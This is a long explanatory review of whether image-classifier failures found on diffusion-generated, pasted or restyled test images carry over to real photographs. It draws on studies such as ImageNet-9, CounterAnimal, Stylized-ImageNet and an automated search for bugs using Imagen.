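# Do failures found on diffusion-generated test images predict failures on real photographs?

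## What would it mean for a generated image to predict a failure on a photograph?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature use the labels from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as dog breeds and household objects. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels on about a million photographs. Researchers then test it on ImageNet photographs kept out of training. A good score shows that the classifier works well on photographs like those it was trained on, but it is weak evidence of how well it works on others.

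Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is later given. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) found that classifiers trained on ImageNet do badly on modern mobile phones because most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009 and show outdated phones. Engineers also worry about shifts caused by weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained object detectors (programs that find and label each thing in a scene) only on clear daytime driving, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

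That kind of test needs photographs of the awkward case, and often there are none. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) notes that taking them by hand gives the most control but is expensive, and may be infeasible for some subjects, such as polar bears. It also found that web searches for uncommon combinations often returned pictures without the object or without the setting. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) adds that existing photographs are seldom labelled with the conditions they show. A classifier is also most likely to fail on combinations that are rare in its training data, so testers most want the photographs that are missing.

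Testers can make pictures with a diffusion text-to-image model, which learns to estimate the random noise that a program has added to captioned images. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written description called the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a tester can make as many pictures as the computing budget allows. Metzen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a freely available model, with 20 steps per picture.

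Prompts usually come from lists. *GenSyn10* (2026), a generated test set for image classification, combines 14 scenes ("a parking lot", "a lakeside shore") with eight kinds of lighting. Metzen and colleagues listed viewpoints, sizes, colours, weathers and backgrounds for a minivan, which gave 18,720 possible descriptions. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of any three traits appeared at least once. With 16 pictures for each description, they had nearly 20,000 pictures of minivans, more than anyone would have gone out and photographed.

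### Two failure rates

Take a classifier, an object y and a condition c, such as a plate and snow. Let P(y, c) be the share of photographs of y under c to which the classifier gives a wrong label, and let G(y, c) be the same share among generated images whose prompt asks for y under c. Both are failure rates. Leaving out the condition gives P(y) and G(y), and for G that means a base prompt that names only the object. The drop is the failure rate with the condition minus the failure rate without it: P(y, c) − P(y) on photographs, G(y, c) − G(y) on generated images. (The name refers to accuracy, which falls as the failure rate rises.)

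Testers want to know P but measure G. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, define a failure on the true distribution of images, but say they have no access to that distribution and use an image generator in its place. Metzen and colleagues do the same, and note that the generator may leave out the condition, draw some other object, or produce something that no camera would. Such invalid images can raise G even when the classifier is not at fault, so Metzen and colleagues score a condition by the median over its 16 pictures to keep a few bad ones from dominating the result.

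Both P and G can vary, even for one classifier and one object. G depends on the generator. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge for vision-language models (models that take an image and text together), compared photographs that people had picked from web searches with pictures from two successive versions of Google's image generator. One model, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, scored 78% on the photographs, 55% on the older generator's pictures and 76% on the newer one's. P depends on which photographs are used. Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed ordinary objects from ImageNet's own categories on a plain grey cloth, which should be an easy test, but most of their 23 classifiers lost between 10 and 50% of accuracy compared with their ImageNet scores, and only two kept the same accuracy.

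Studies also differ in which errors they count as failures. Wiles and colleagues don't count confusions between classes that are close together in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so their failure rates are very low.

Nothing in these definitions forces G to resemble P. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) deliberately built the worst case by training a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. It failed on at most 0.5% of new generated images and on as many as 99.25% of new photographs. A tester with only the generated images would have passed it. They add that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. Across 90 ordinary network designs, failure rates on generated images and on photographs rose and fell together, with a squared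 correlation as high as 0.92 for one generator. This is encouraging but doesn't quite answer the question, because those networks were trained only on generated images, whereas the classifiers that testers care about were trained mostly on photographs.

A generated image's realistic appearance is only weak evidence that a failure on it predicts a failure on a photograph. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of faked legal evidence, people flagged only about half of the images from three current generators as synthetic, which is close to guessing. Odunlami and colleagues trained a neural network to tell generated images from photographs, and it was almost perfectly accurate on four generators from the same period. A classifier's answers could also depend on whatever difference that network detected, but whether they do has to be tested.

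### What a generated test might get right

In a hypothetical example, a classifier mislabels 10% of photographs of an object in normal surroundings and 25% of those in snow. It mislabels 2% of generated images of the same object made with the base prompt and 12% of those made when the prompt adds snow.

| | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, normal surroundings | 10% | 2% |
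| Failure rate, snow | 25% | 12% |
| Drop | 15 points | 10 points |
| Snow rate divided by normal rate | 2.5 | 6 |
| Share of correct answers lost in snow | 17% | 10% |

The generated test predicted the failure if the question is only whether snow hurts the model's performance. A more exact answer depends on which quantity was supposed to carry over from generated images to photographs, and there are at least five candidates.

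In the most demanding sense, predicting failures means giving the same failure rate as real photographs. Someone deciding whether to use the classifier on a snowplough route needs to know that it will be wrong a quarter of the time, but the generated images give a failure rate of 12%.

The drop is less sensitive to error, because a constant error cancels out in the subtraction. If the generated pictures had been 8 points easier than photographs everywhere, the drop would have been exactly right. Here the gap grows from 8 points in normal surroundings to 13 in snow, so the drop is 5 points too small.

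Snow multiplies the classifier's errors by 6 on generated images and by 2.5 on photographs, so the ratio from generated images overstates the harm, while the same data understate it in percentage points. The ratio is inflated whenever the generated baseline is very low, because the baseline is the divisor. Wiles and colleagues found that a standard classifier got generated Persian cats wrong 0.11% of the time at baseline, 0.64% with a green background and 8.15% when the cats were walking in snow, about a seventy-fold increase for snow. The same classifier fails on 16% of the Persian cats in ImageNet's own test photographs, so a seventy-fold increase there is impossible, as it would exceed 100%. A large multiple can also describe a rare error. In the same study, putting a fly on a flower made the answer "bee" 497 times more frequent, but it was still the answer for only 0.72% of the pictures.

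A tester may care less about failure rates than about the pattern of errors, meaning which conditions are worst and which wrong label appears. Continuing the invented example, suppose fog causes 20% failures on photographs and 14% on generated images. The generated rate is then closer to the truth for fog than for snow, yet the generated test ranks fog as worse than snow, although snow is worse on photographs. The tester can check wrong labels separately by counting only the failures that produce one particular label. In the minivan test, Metzen and colleagues found that one classifier labeled a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest "snowplow" in 300 of 1,000 generated pictures. If the classifier also labels photographs of orange minivans in snow "snowplow", the tester has learned something useful about it even if the true share is far from 30%. Two failure rates may also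 agree while the errors that produce them are completely different.

Generated images might also predict which of two models fails less on photographs, which is what a buyer choosing between them needs to know. A test that makes every model look better or worse by a similar amount will still rank them correctly. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models agreed with people less often on synthetic street scenes than on photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The rankings matched less closely in *RealityBench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can document physical work. It includes three questions, such as reading a tape measure, that 22 models answered on both synthetic pictures and real photographs. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation,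 ran from 0.63 to 0.79 depending on the question. That is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but probably not enough to choose between models ranked close together.

The last candidate is predicting whether the classifier fails on a given photograph from whether it fails on the corresponding generated image. Getting every failure rate right would settle the drops, the worst conditions and the order of models, but it wouldn't show which photographs the classifier gets wrong. For example, a classifier might fail on 25 of 100 photographs of the object in snow and on 12 of their generated counterparts. If the two sets of failures are unrelated, about 3 of those 12 counterparts will correspond to photographs that the classifier also gets wrong. If the two sets overlap as much as possible, all 12 will, but the other 13 failures on photographs will still be missed. A tester needs this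 kind of prediction to find particular dangerous scenes, but not to list risky conditions.

### Photographs to check against

Each of these comparisons needs matched photographs, which are real images of the same objects under the same conditions as the generated ones. The closer the match, the more we can learn from a disagreement between results on the two sets, and the options for matching differ a lot.

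The best test is to photograph the same objects under both conditions. Vendrow and colleagues did this on a tiny scale, with a real plate on a table and in the grass, with food and without. Kotseruba and Tsotsos did it on a large scale. They fixed a camera to a tripod in a blacked-out room and laid out 100 arrangements of everyday objects, each lit at two levels (roughly an overcast day and twilight). They ran through every combination of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity, which left 37,558 usable photographs. The objects never moved, so any change in a model's answers came from the light or the camera. Even with still objects on a table, each pass at one light level took 40 to 60 minutes, which works out to about 130 to 200 hours of shooting.

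Outdoor photographs are harder to match closely. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove through Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, drove the same routes again on clear days, and used satellite positions to pair the frames. Each of the 4,006 adverse scenes, 1,000 of them snowy, has a clear-weather partner taken from nearly the same spot. The street is the same in both, but the traffic may differ. ObjectNet, for which people posed household objects against chosen backgrounds at home, also belongs near the looser end of the scale.

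The next option works in the opposite direction, generating a twin from a photograph. Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats, had a vision-language model caption each one, and gave the captions to four image generators as prompts. Twins are well suited to checking verdicts on single images, and they are easy to make once the photographs exist. But the generator has only the caption to work from, so if the caption leaves out the bear's pose or the angle of the light, the generator fills these in with whatever it tends to draw. And a tester without photographs of plates in snow can't make twins for that case.

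More often, researchers search the web. Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to collect 30 photographs for each of four queries, such as "fly on flower". Metzen and colleagues picked 16 photographs of orange minivans in snow from LAION-5B, a huge set of web images with accompanying text, first by automatic similarity and then by hand. With 16 photographs, one error moves the failure rate by about six percentage points. The photographs are also matched only by the words that describe them. A search for an object and a search for the same kind of object in snow return photographs of different objects, taken by different photographers and quite possibly for different reasons, so a drop in accuracy between the two sets may have little to do with snow.

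The loosest match is a photographic benchmark built by someone else for another purpose. Even if it is large and carefully labelled, it may share only the name of the condition with the generated test. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* combines two such collections, using clear-day training scenes from BDD100K, an American driving set, and bad-weather scenes from ACDC. When a detector does worse on ACDC's snow, the country and camera have changed along with the weather, and we can't separate their effects using the failure rates. Sakaridis and colleagues had paired these snowy photographs with clear-weather views of the same streets. Used with those views, the photographs are about the strongest outdoor match available, but without them they are only a loose match.

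## How well did cut-and-paste and restyled images stand in for real backgrounds and textures?

Researchers were testing classifiers on altered photographs before diffusion models could generate convincing images. They cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it onto another, or used a program to repaint a photograph in a different texture. A classifier may fail on such an image because of the new background or texture, or because of something the alteration added, such as a ragged edge. Generated images have the same problem, but the older methods are simpler, so it is easier to see where the extra errors come from.

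### Cutting objects out and pasting them

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test set called ImageNet-9 from photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and musical instrument. They cut the object out of each photograph with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. To make empty backgrounds, they removed the rectangle around the object and filled the hole by repeating a strip of the scenery next to it. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network because it might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. They then pasted the cut-out objects onto the empty backgrounds and threw out the worst results by hand.

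Three versions paste the object onto a different background. In Mixed-Same, the background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a dog is pasted where another dog was. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a randomly chosen class. In Mixed-Next, it always comes from the next class on the list, so the background consistently matches one particular wrong class. Four more versions show either the object alone on black or the background alone, with the object blacked out in one of two ways or covered with more background. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, on the main versions. Guessing would score 11%.

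| Version | What the image shows | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The untouched photograph | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | Object pasted onto a background from its own class | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | Object pasted onto a background from a random class | 76.3% |
| Only-BG-T | Background alone, with the hole filled in | 17.8% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by subtracting Mixed-Rand accuracy from Mixed-Same accuracy. The difference is 6.0 points for ResNet-50 and between 6 and 14 points for the five ImageNet classifiers they tested. Both sets of images were cut and pasted in the same way, so the accuracy lost to this editing should mostly cancel out.

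Cutting and pasting caused a large drop in accuracy, with ResNet-50 losing 13.9 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, although the background still suggested the right answer. For all five classifiers, cutting and pasting lowered accuracy more than the change to a random background did. A tester who compared only Mixed-Rand with the originals would have reported a drop of 19.9 points and attributed all of it to the background, which is more than three times the 6.0 points that the random background added.

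Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage to rough edges and small traces of the old background around the object. A pasted object also keeps the lighting of its old scene, casts no shadow in the new one and may be the wrong size for it. A network they trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, apparently by using the size of the hole where the object had been.

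The subtraction is accurate only if cutting does equal harm on both kinds of background. A rough outline around a green insect probably matters less on another leaf than on a road, which would make the 6 points an overestimate. Leftover scraps of the original scenery lower the estimate, because they give the classifier a hint in Mixed-Rand that it wouldn't have if the object were really somewhere else.

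In the same work, 87.5% of objects had at least one background in the collection that made a classifier answer with the background's class. This figure reflects the worst case for each object among a great many backgrounds, and the failure rate on a typical background is far lower.

### Photographs of things in unusual places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a change of background with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Their classifier, trained on images from some locations in the American Southwest, was wrong on 19.06% of test images from those locations and 41.04% from new locations in the same region with the same species. Accuracy also fell on ImageNet-9, but the 22-point drop here is well above the 6 to 14 points that Xiao and colleagues measured.

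A new location brings more than new scenery, though. Some of the cameras used infrared and others a white flash, and the animals might pass nearer or at a different angle. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the failure rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the drop shrank to about 11 points. The half of the drop that cropping removed is a rough estimate of what the surroundings contributed, and it falls inside the ImageNet-9 range. This may be partly luck, because the classifiers and the tasks were different and a crop also makes the animal bigger. (In ratios, cropping seems to make things worse, since the new locations multiplied the failure rate by 2.2 on full images and by 2.4 on crops.)

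ObjectNet is harder to compare. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), online workers used a phone app to take its 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, varying the rotation and viewpoint along with the background. Its makers reported accuracy 40 to 45 points below ImageNet's. Two re-analyses, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), found that classifiers did much better on the object alone than on the whole scene, but the improvement was at most 30 points, which left a gap of at least 15. *ObjectNet Dataset* attributes the improvement partly to removing clutter, which is less common in ImageNet photographs. Ordinary backgrounds can be cluttered too, so even the part of the drop that cropping recovers doesn't measure the effect of an unusual background.

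*FOCUS* (2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of the setting, with about 21,000 images labelled by location, weather and time of day. Several popular ImageNet classifiers did worse on images with uncommon settings, which is again an effect in the same direction as ImageNet-9's.

The best pair of results for comparing the sizes of accuracy drops involves CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a picture matches a text and can classify the picture by comparing it with each class name. The cut-and-paste result in this pair uses Waterbirds, a set of birds cut out and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP was right on 88.3% of water birds over water and 70.1% over land, a drop of 18 points. For land birds the drop was 9 points, from 99.1% over land to 90.5% over water.

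CounterAnimal provides the real photographs for this comparison. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it because the makers of earlier test sets had typically chosen images using ImageNet-trained classifiers. It sorts photographs of each animal into those with a common background and those with a plausible but unusual one. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, report that over the whole set another CLIP model was wrong on 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the unusual group. That 14.5-point drop in accuracy is between the two Waterbirds figures, so here the pasted images and the photographs seem to agree on the size of the drop as well as its direction.

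The agreement is weaker than it looks, because CLIP's own errors helped define the unusual group. According to *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), the collectors measured CLIP's accuracy on the photographs, then looked for backgrounds that appeared where accuracy was low. This made a gap for CLIP more or less certain. Wang and colleagues found that the same backgrounds had only limited influence on ImageNet-trained classifiers. The photographs also include duplicates and some in which no animal is visible.

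It also isn't clear that the background causes the gap. Agarwal and colleagues divided each image into regions, hid one region at a time from CLIP and measured how much the match between image and label fell. They attributed an error to the background if the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. Only 6.23% of errors in the common group and 7.26% in the unusual group met this test. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar-looking animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. In some classes, as with the flamingos, the pose also differed between the groups.

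This method finds errors in which the background led CLIP to a wrong label. It would probably miss a polar bear that CLIP mislabelled because there was no snow, since CLIP would then have based the wrong label on the bear itself. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a more direct check. For some CLIP models, the gap between the groups remained after the testers turned the background grey and cropped the picture to the animal. For those models, something other than the background must have made the unusual group harder, at least in part.

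Xiao and colleagues could put exactly the same dog on two backgrounds, though pasting damages the picture. Collecting photographs avoids that damage but doesn't hold the object fixed, so CounterAnimal compares different animals in different poses.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using an image-editing model. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had the model put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and more than 50 points for others. But they compared the edited images with untouched ImageNet photographs and had no control equivalent to Mixed-Same, so the 23.78 points include any accuracy lost because the editing model slightly changed the object or its outline. On ImageNet-9, comparing against untouched photographs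 would have given ResNet-50 a drop of 19.9 points, while the controlled comparison gives 6.0.

### Repainting a photograph in another texture

The usual test of texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used style transfer. This method uses a neural network to adjust a picture until it has the layout of one photograph and the same combinations of small patterns as another, regardless of where those patterns appear. The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 close-ups of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, to make 1,280 texture-shape conflict images in 16 categories. A typical image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

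Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The networks mostly chose the texture. AlexNet chose the shape 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues also used a faster form of style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five answers for 92.9% of ImageNet photographs but only 16.4% of the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave the shape in 81% of its decisions on the conflict images. Training on both the original and repainted images also improved object detection in ordinary photographs, from 70.7 to 74.0 on a standard score, and made the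 network more robust to most artificial corruptions, such as added fog. Training on restyled images can therefore change how a network performs on photographs, but that doesn't mean failures on restyled images are good predictors of failures on photographs. The conflict images in particular have since drawn a lot of criticism.

Many of the conflict images are hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a keyboard repainted in elephant skin, where the keyboard can hardly be seen. When ImageNet-trained networks could answer with any of their 1,000 labels, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers were neither. The shares that Geirhos and colleagues published leave out such answers, so a network that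 recognised 8% of shapes and 2% of textures would get the same shape share as one that recognised 80% and 20%. People also had trouble. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 on which shape an image showed and 0.29 on which texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainting also carries over colours and bits of outline, and that it covers the background, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. In a real photograph, an object made of an odd material doesn't change the background. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background but left it on the object, the shape share rose substantially and consistently across 86 networks. Burgert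 and colleagues add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a simpler test, weakening one kind of information at a time in photographs from the same 16 categories. They tested 20 people and a range of networks. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy after a filter smoothed away fine surface detail and mostly kept the edges, which one would not expect of a network that depends on texture. When they cut each picture into 36 tiles and shuffled them, which breaks up the outlines of small parts, ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy, while people kept 76%. On the shuffled pictures, ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent network, kept 65%.

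The difference Geirhos and colleagues found between networks and people therefore still holds, but it is smaller for newer networks and seems to have more to do with small pieces of shape than with texture. Shuffled tiles have straight seams that photographs don't have, so some of the loss may come from them.

Kim and colleagues built another image set, with ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each image shows one cue in clean form. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these images and 0.77 on the original conflict images. The value may be so close to 0.5 partly because Kim and colleagues picked classes that one cue is enough to identify.

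Their results on newer models and on damaged ones are more worrying for the original test. All three of the CLIP-type models they tried clearly preferred shape on the new images, but only one did on the old images. When they damaged networks by storing their numbers at lower and lower precision, accuracy fell and the shape share on the old images rose. The networks probably lost their ability to recognize textures faster than their ability to recognize shapes, which would raise the share even if they got no better at using shape.

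### Real objects in unusual materials

The conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, have no exact counterpart in real photographs. The closest is an object made of the wrong material. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested both artificial and real versions of such objects in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*.

Baker and colleagues made artificial images by filling 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with golf-ball dimples and a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in 5 cases and the surface in 4. For a real counterpart, they collected 20 photographs of glass figurines, half of animals and half of man-made objects. People recognise such figurines easily, but neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave the right top answer for any of them. VGG-19 had the right answer among its top five for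 two, a shark and a grand piano. Baker and colleagues then tried five more glass pianos, and it missed them all.

The networks did very badly on both sets, with similar failure rates of 35 of 40 and 20 of 20. A classifier that is right one time in ten would still get all 20 pictures wrong about one time in eight, so the two rates may not differ at all. The drop in accuracy can't be measured for either set, because Baker and colleagues didn't test matched photographs of the same objects in their usual materials. The glass may also not be the only cause of the failures, since a glass goose is tiny and simplified, and usually stands in front of a plain backdrop.

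The wrong labels for the silhouettes and the glass figures agree less well. The networks labelled many of the glass figures as kitchenware, and the top five answers for the peacock included "water jug" and "pitcher". This makes sense, because photographs usually show those things in glass. The networks seldom gave the filled silhouettes the label that matched their surface. VGG-19's top three answers for an aeroplane covered in otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". It may not have recognised the fur because the patch was flat, with no shading and no curve around the body of the aeroplane. A tester could have predicted from the silhouettes that the networks would fail on glass animals, but probably not that they would call them jugs.

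AlexNet and VGG-19 were already old when Baker and colleagues tested them, and today's classifiers may well do better on glass objects. The re-tests by Burgert and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues don't show whether this is true, because they used filtered, shuffled or specially constructed images and no objects in unusual materials.

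## Do failures found on generated images reappear on photographs?

A tester who finds a failure on diffusion-generated images of an ordinary scene, such as a fly on a flower, can look for the same failure on photographs of that scene. This isn't possible for a cat with elephant skin, because no such photographs exist. Wiles and colleagues checked failures this way in 2022, using an automatic search to find the scenes that caused errors.

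### A search that starts from the classifier's errors

The classifier was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the standard design also used in the cut-and-paste tests, and Google's Imagen generated the images. The search begins with a base prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The classifier labels the images, and the program keeps those for which none of the classifier's top three labels is correct or closely related to the correct one.

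The program then sorts these errors by wrong label and groups the ones that look alike, so that each group is likely to have a single cause. Flamingo, a model that describes images, writes captions for each group. Wiles and colleagues gave it three example pictures with hand-written descriptions to imitate, the only manual description in the process. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and the colour green. Any of these, or none, might be the reason for the error.

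The program generates new pictures from the caption and measures the failure rate on them. It tries each sentence of the caption separately and then drops adjectives from the best one, so "it is on a yellow flower" becomes "it is on a flower". The new pictures share little with the original errors except what the words describe. If the failure rate stays high, the cause is probably the flower, or something that Imagen tends to draw along with flowers.

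Wiles and colleagues picked three labels at random and chose one wrong label to study for each. The table shows the failure rates with the base prompt and with the added condition.

| True label and wrong label | Condition | Any failure | Only the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, snow leopard | The background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, bee | It is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
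| Crayfish, chainlink fence | It is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | 0.00047% → 1.73% |

Failures of any kind became six to nine times as frequent, while the chosen wrong labels became 497 times as frequent for the fly and 3,721 times for the crayfish. Because these errors are so rare, Wiles and colleagues generated pictures until 20 had the chosen wrong label. That took about 1.4 million fly pictures with the base prompt and 2,800 with the flower. Each count includes only 20 errors, so the factor of 497 is uncertain, with a rough 95% range of about 270 to 920. Even a 270-fold increase leaves no doubt about the effect on Imagen's pictures.

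Only about a sixth of the misclassified flowers were labeled as bees, though. The rest got other wrong labels, which the later check on photographs did not count.

Wiles and colleagues also repeated the fly test with two Vision Transformers, a newer type of classifier that does much better on ImageNet. Both mistook flies for bees more often when the flies were on flowers, by factors of 114 and 13.5, though the better classifiers made the error far less often.

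Before testing photographs, Wiles and colleagues tried two other generators, with 30 pictures per prompt. On DALL-E 2's pictures, the classifier labelled none of the plain flies "bee" but 9 of the flies on flowers. It labelled none of the plain crayfish "chainlink fence" but 4 of the crayfish in nets. On Stable Diffusion's pictures, it made the same errors on 1 plain fly and 2 flies on flowers, and on 4 plain crayfish and 16 crayfish in nets.

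The direction was the same every time, but the failure rates were very different. The classifier recognised only 18 of DALL-E 2's 30 plain flies, a failure rate of 40%, compared with 0.48% on Imagen's. Part of that gap may come from stricter counting, because the count for DALL-E 2 seems to accept only the exact answer "fly". The three generators are also not fully independent. All of them learned from captioned pictures, many from the web, and they may share errors that photographs don't have, such as drawing a fly on a flower with a bee's stripes.

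### Sixty flies and sixty crayfish

Wiles and colleagues searched Google Images for "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net", and took 30 photographs containing the animal for each search. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers "bee" and four of the crayfish in nets "chainlink fence". It made neither mistake on the photographs from the "fly" and "crayfish" searches. They conclude that the failures extend to real photographs.

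Six errors are not many, so the result could be due to chance. If flowers make no difference, the two "bee" errors were equally likely to fall on any two of the 60 fly photographs. The chance that both fall among the 30 with flowers is 30/60 × 29/59, or about 0.25. The chance that both fall among the 30 without flowers is the same, so the chance of a split this extreme in either direction is about 0.49, which is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

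For the crayfish, the chance that all four errors fall among the nets is 30/60 × 29/59 × 28/58 × 27/57, or about 0.056. Doubling this gives about 0.11.

| Comparison | Errors without the condition | Errors with it | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, fly taken for bee | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.49 |
| Photographs, crayfish taken for fence | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |
| Photographs, both together | 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.03 |
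| DALL-E 2, fly taken for bee | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.002 |
| DALL-E 2, crayfish taken for fence | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0.11 |

Neither photograph comparison is significant at the 5% level by itself. Pooling them gives a p-value of about 0.03, but the decision to pool was made for this report after seeing the counts, and choosing among several ways of combining results gives a p-value below 0.05 by luck more than one time in twenty. On the other hand, results on the generated images had already predicted which group would have more errors, so one could argue for testing only in that direction, which halves every p-value. The crayfish comparison would then narrowly miss the 5% level, at 0.056, and the fly comparison would still be far from it, at 0.25.

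The results on photographs point in the direction the generated images predicted, but the evidence is modest. Wiles and colleagues ran significance tests on the same two failures, but on generated images, where they could sample as many as they liked, and both p-values were below 0.0002. The failures are therefore very likely real on Imagen's images, but these tests don't show whether they occur on photographs.

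The photographs also produced more errors than Imagen's rates imply. At Imagen's rate of 0.72%, 30 photographs of flies on flowers would contain about 0.2 flies misclassified as bees on average, with an 80% chance of none. The error rates on the photographs were 7% (two in 30) and 13% (four in 30). One reason may be that photographs of these animals are harder to classify, since the same classifier fails on 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish in ImageNet's own test set. Another may be that the search changed the kind of fly as well as the background, because many of the flies that people photograph on flowers are hoverflies, whose markings imitate bees and wasps.

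### Thirty-six more pairs

Wiles and colleagues also ran a larger check, which they discuss much less. Their search had found 36 more pairs of a true label and a wrong one, each with a caption that made the error more frequent on generated images. They automatically downloaded the first 100 Google Images results for both the base prompt and the caption, then ran five ResNet-50s, trained from different random starting points, on all the images.

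Only 6 of the 36 pairs produced the predicted wrong label on any photograph. In all six, the error was more frequent with the condition than without it. If the condition made no difference, this would happen about one time in 64, so it is reasonable evidence that the direction of the effect carries over to photographs for these pairs. The table shows four of the six, with rates on photographs averaged over the five networks.

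| True label and wrong label | Condition | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, hummingbird | Flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| African chameleon, agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse, submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter, candle | With a flame coming out | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

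The flying robin is the best match in the study. Its error rate rises by about 7 percentage points on generated images and 9 on photographs, and a rise from 1 error in 100 to 10 would have a p-value of about 0.01. The other three rises on photographs are too small to distinguish from chance with 100 photographs, and their sizes don't match the rises on generated images. Among these four pairs, the lighter has the largest rise on generated images, 36 points, and the smallest on photographs, 2 points.

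In the other 30 pairs, none of the five networks gave the predicted wrong label for any photograph, with or without the condition. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs for the failure to show, which is a good explanation for many pairs. If the failure rate is 1%, there is about a 37% chance that 100 photographs contain no failures.

This explanation doesn't work for the pairs with high error rates, however. In 12 of the 30, the error rate on generated images with the condition was above 3%, and at that rate the chance of finding no errors in 100 photographs is below 5%. The classifier mistook 41.67% of generated white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs, and 75% of generated white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls. These rates seem to rest on very few pictures (41.67% is 5 out of 12), so the true rates could be a good deal lower. But even if the classifier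 mistook only 15% of real white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 photographs would be less than one in ten million.

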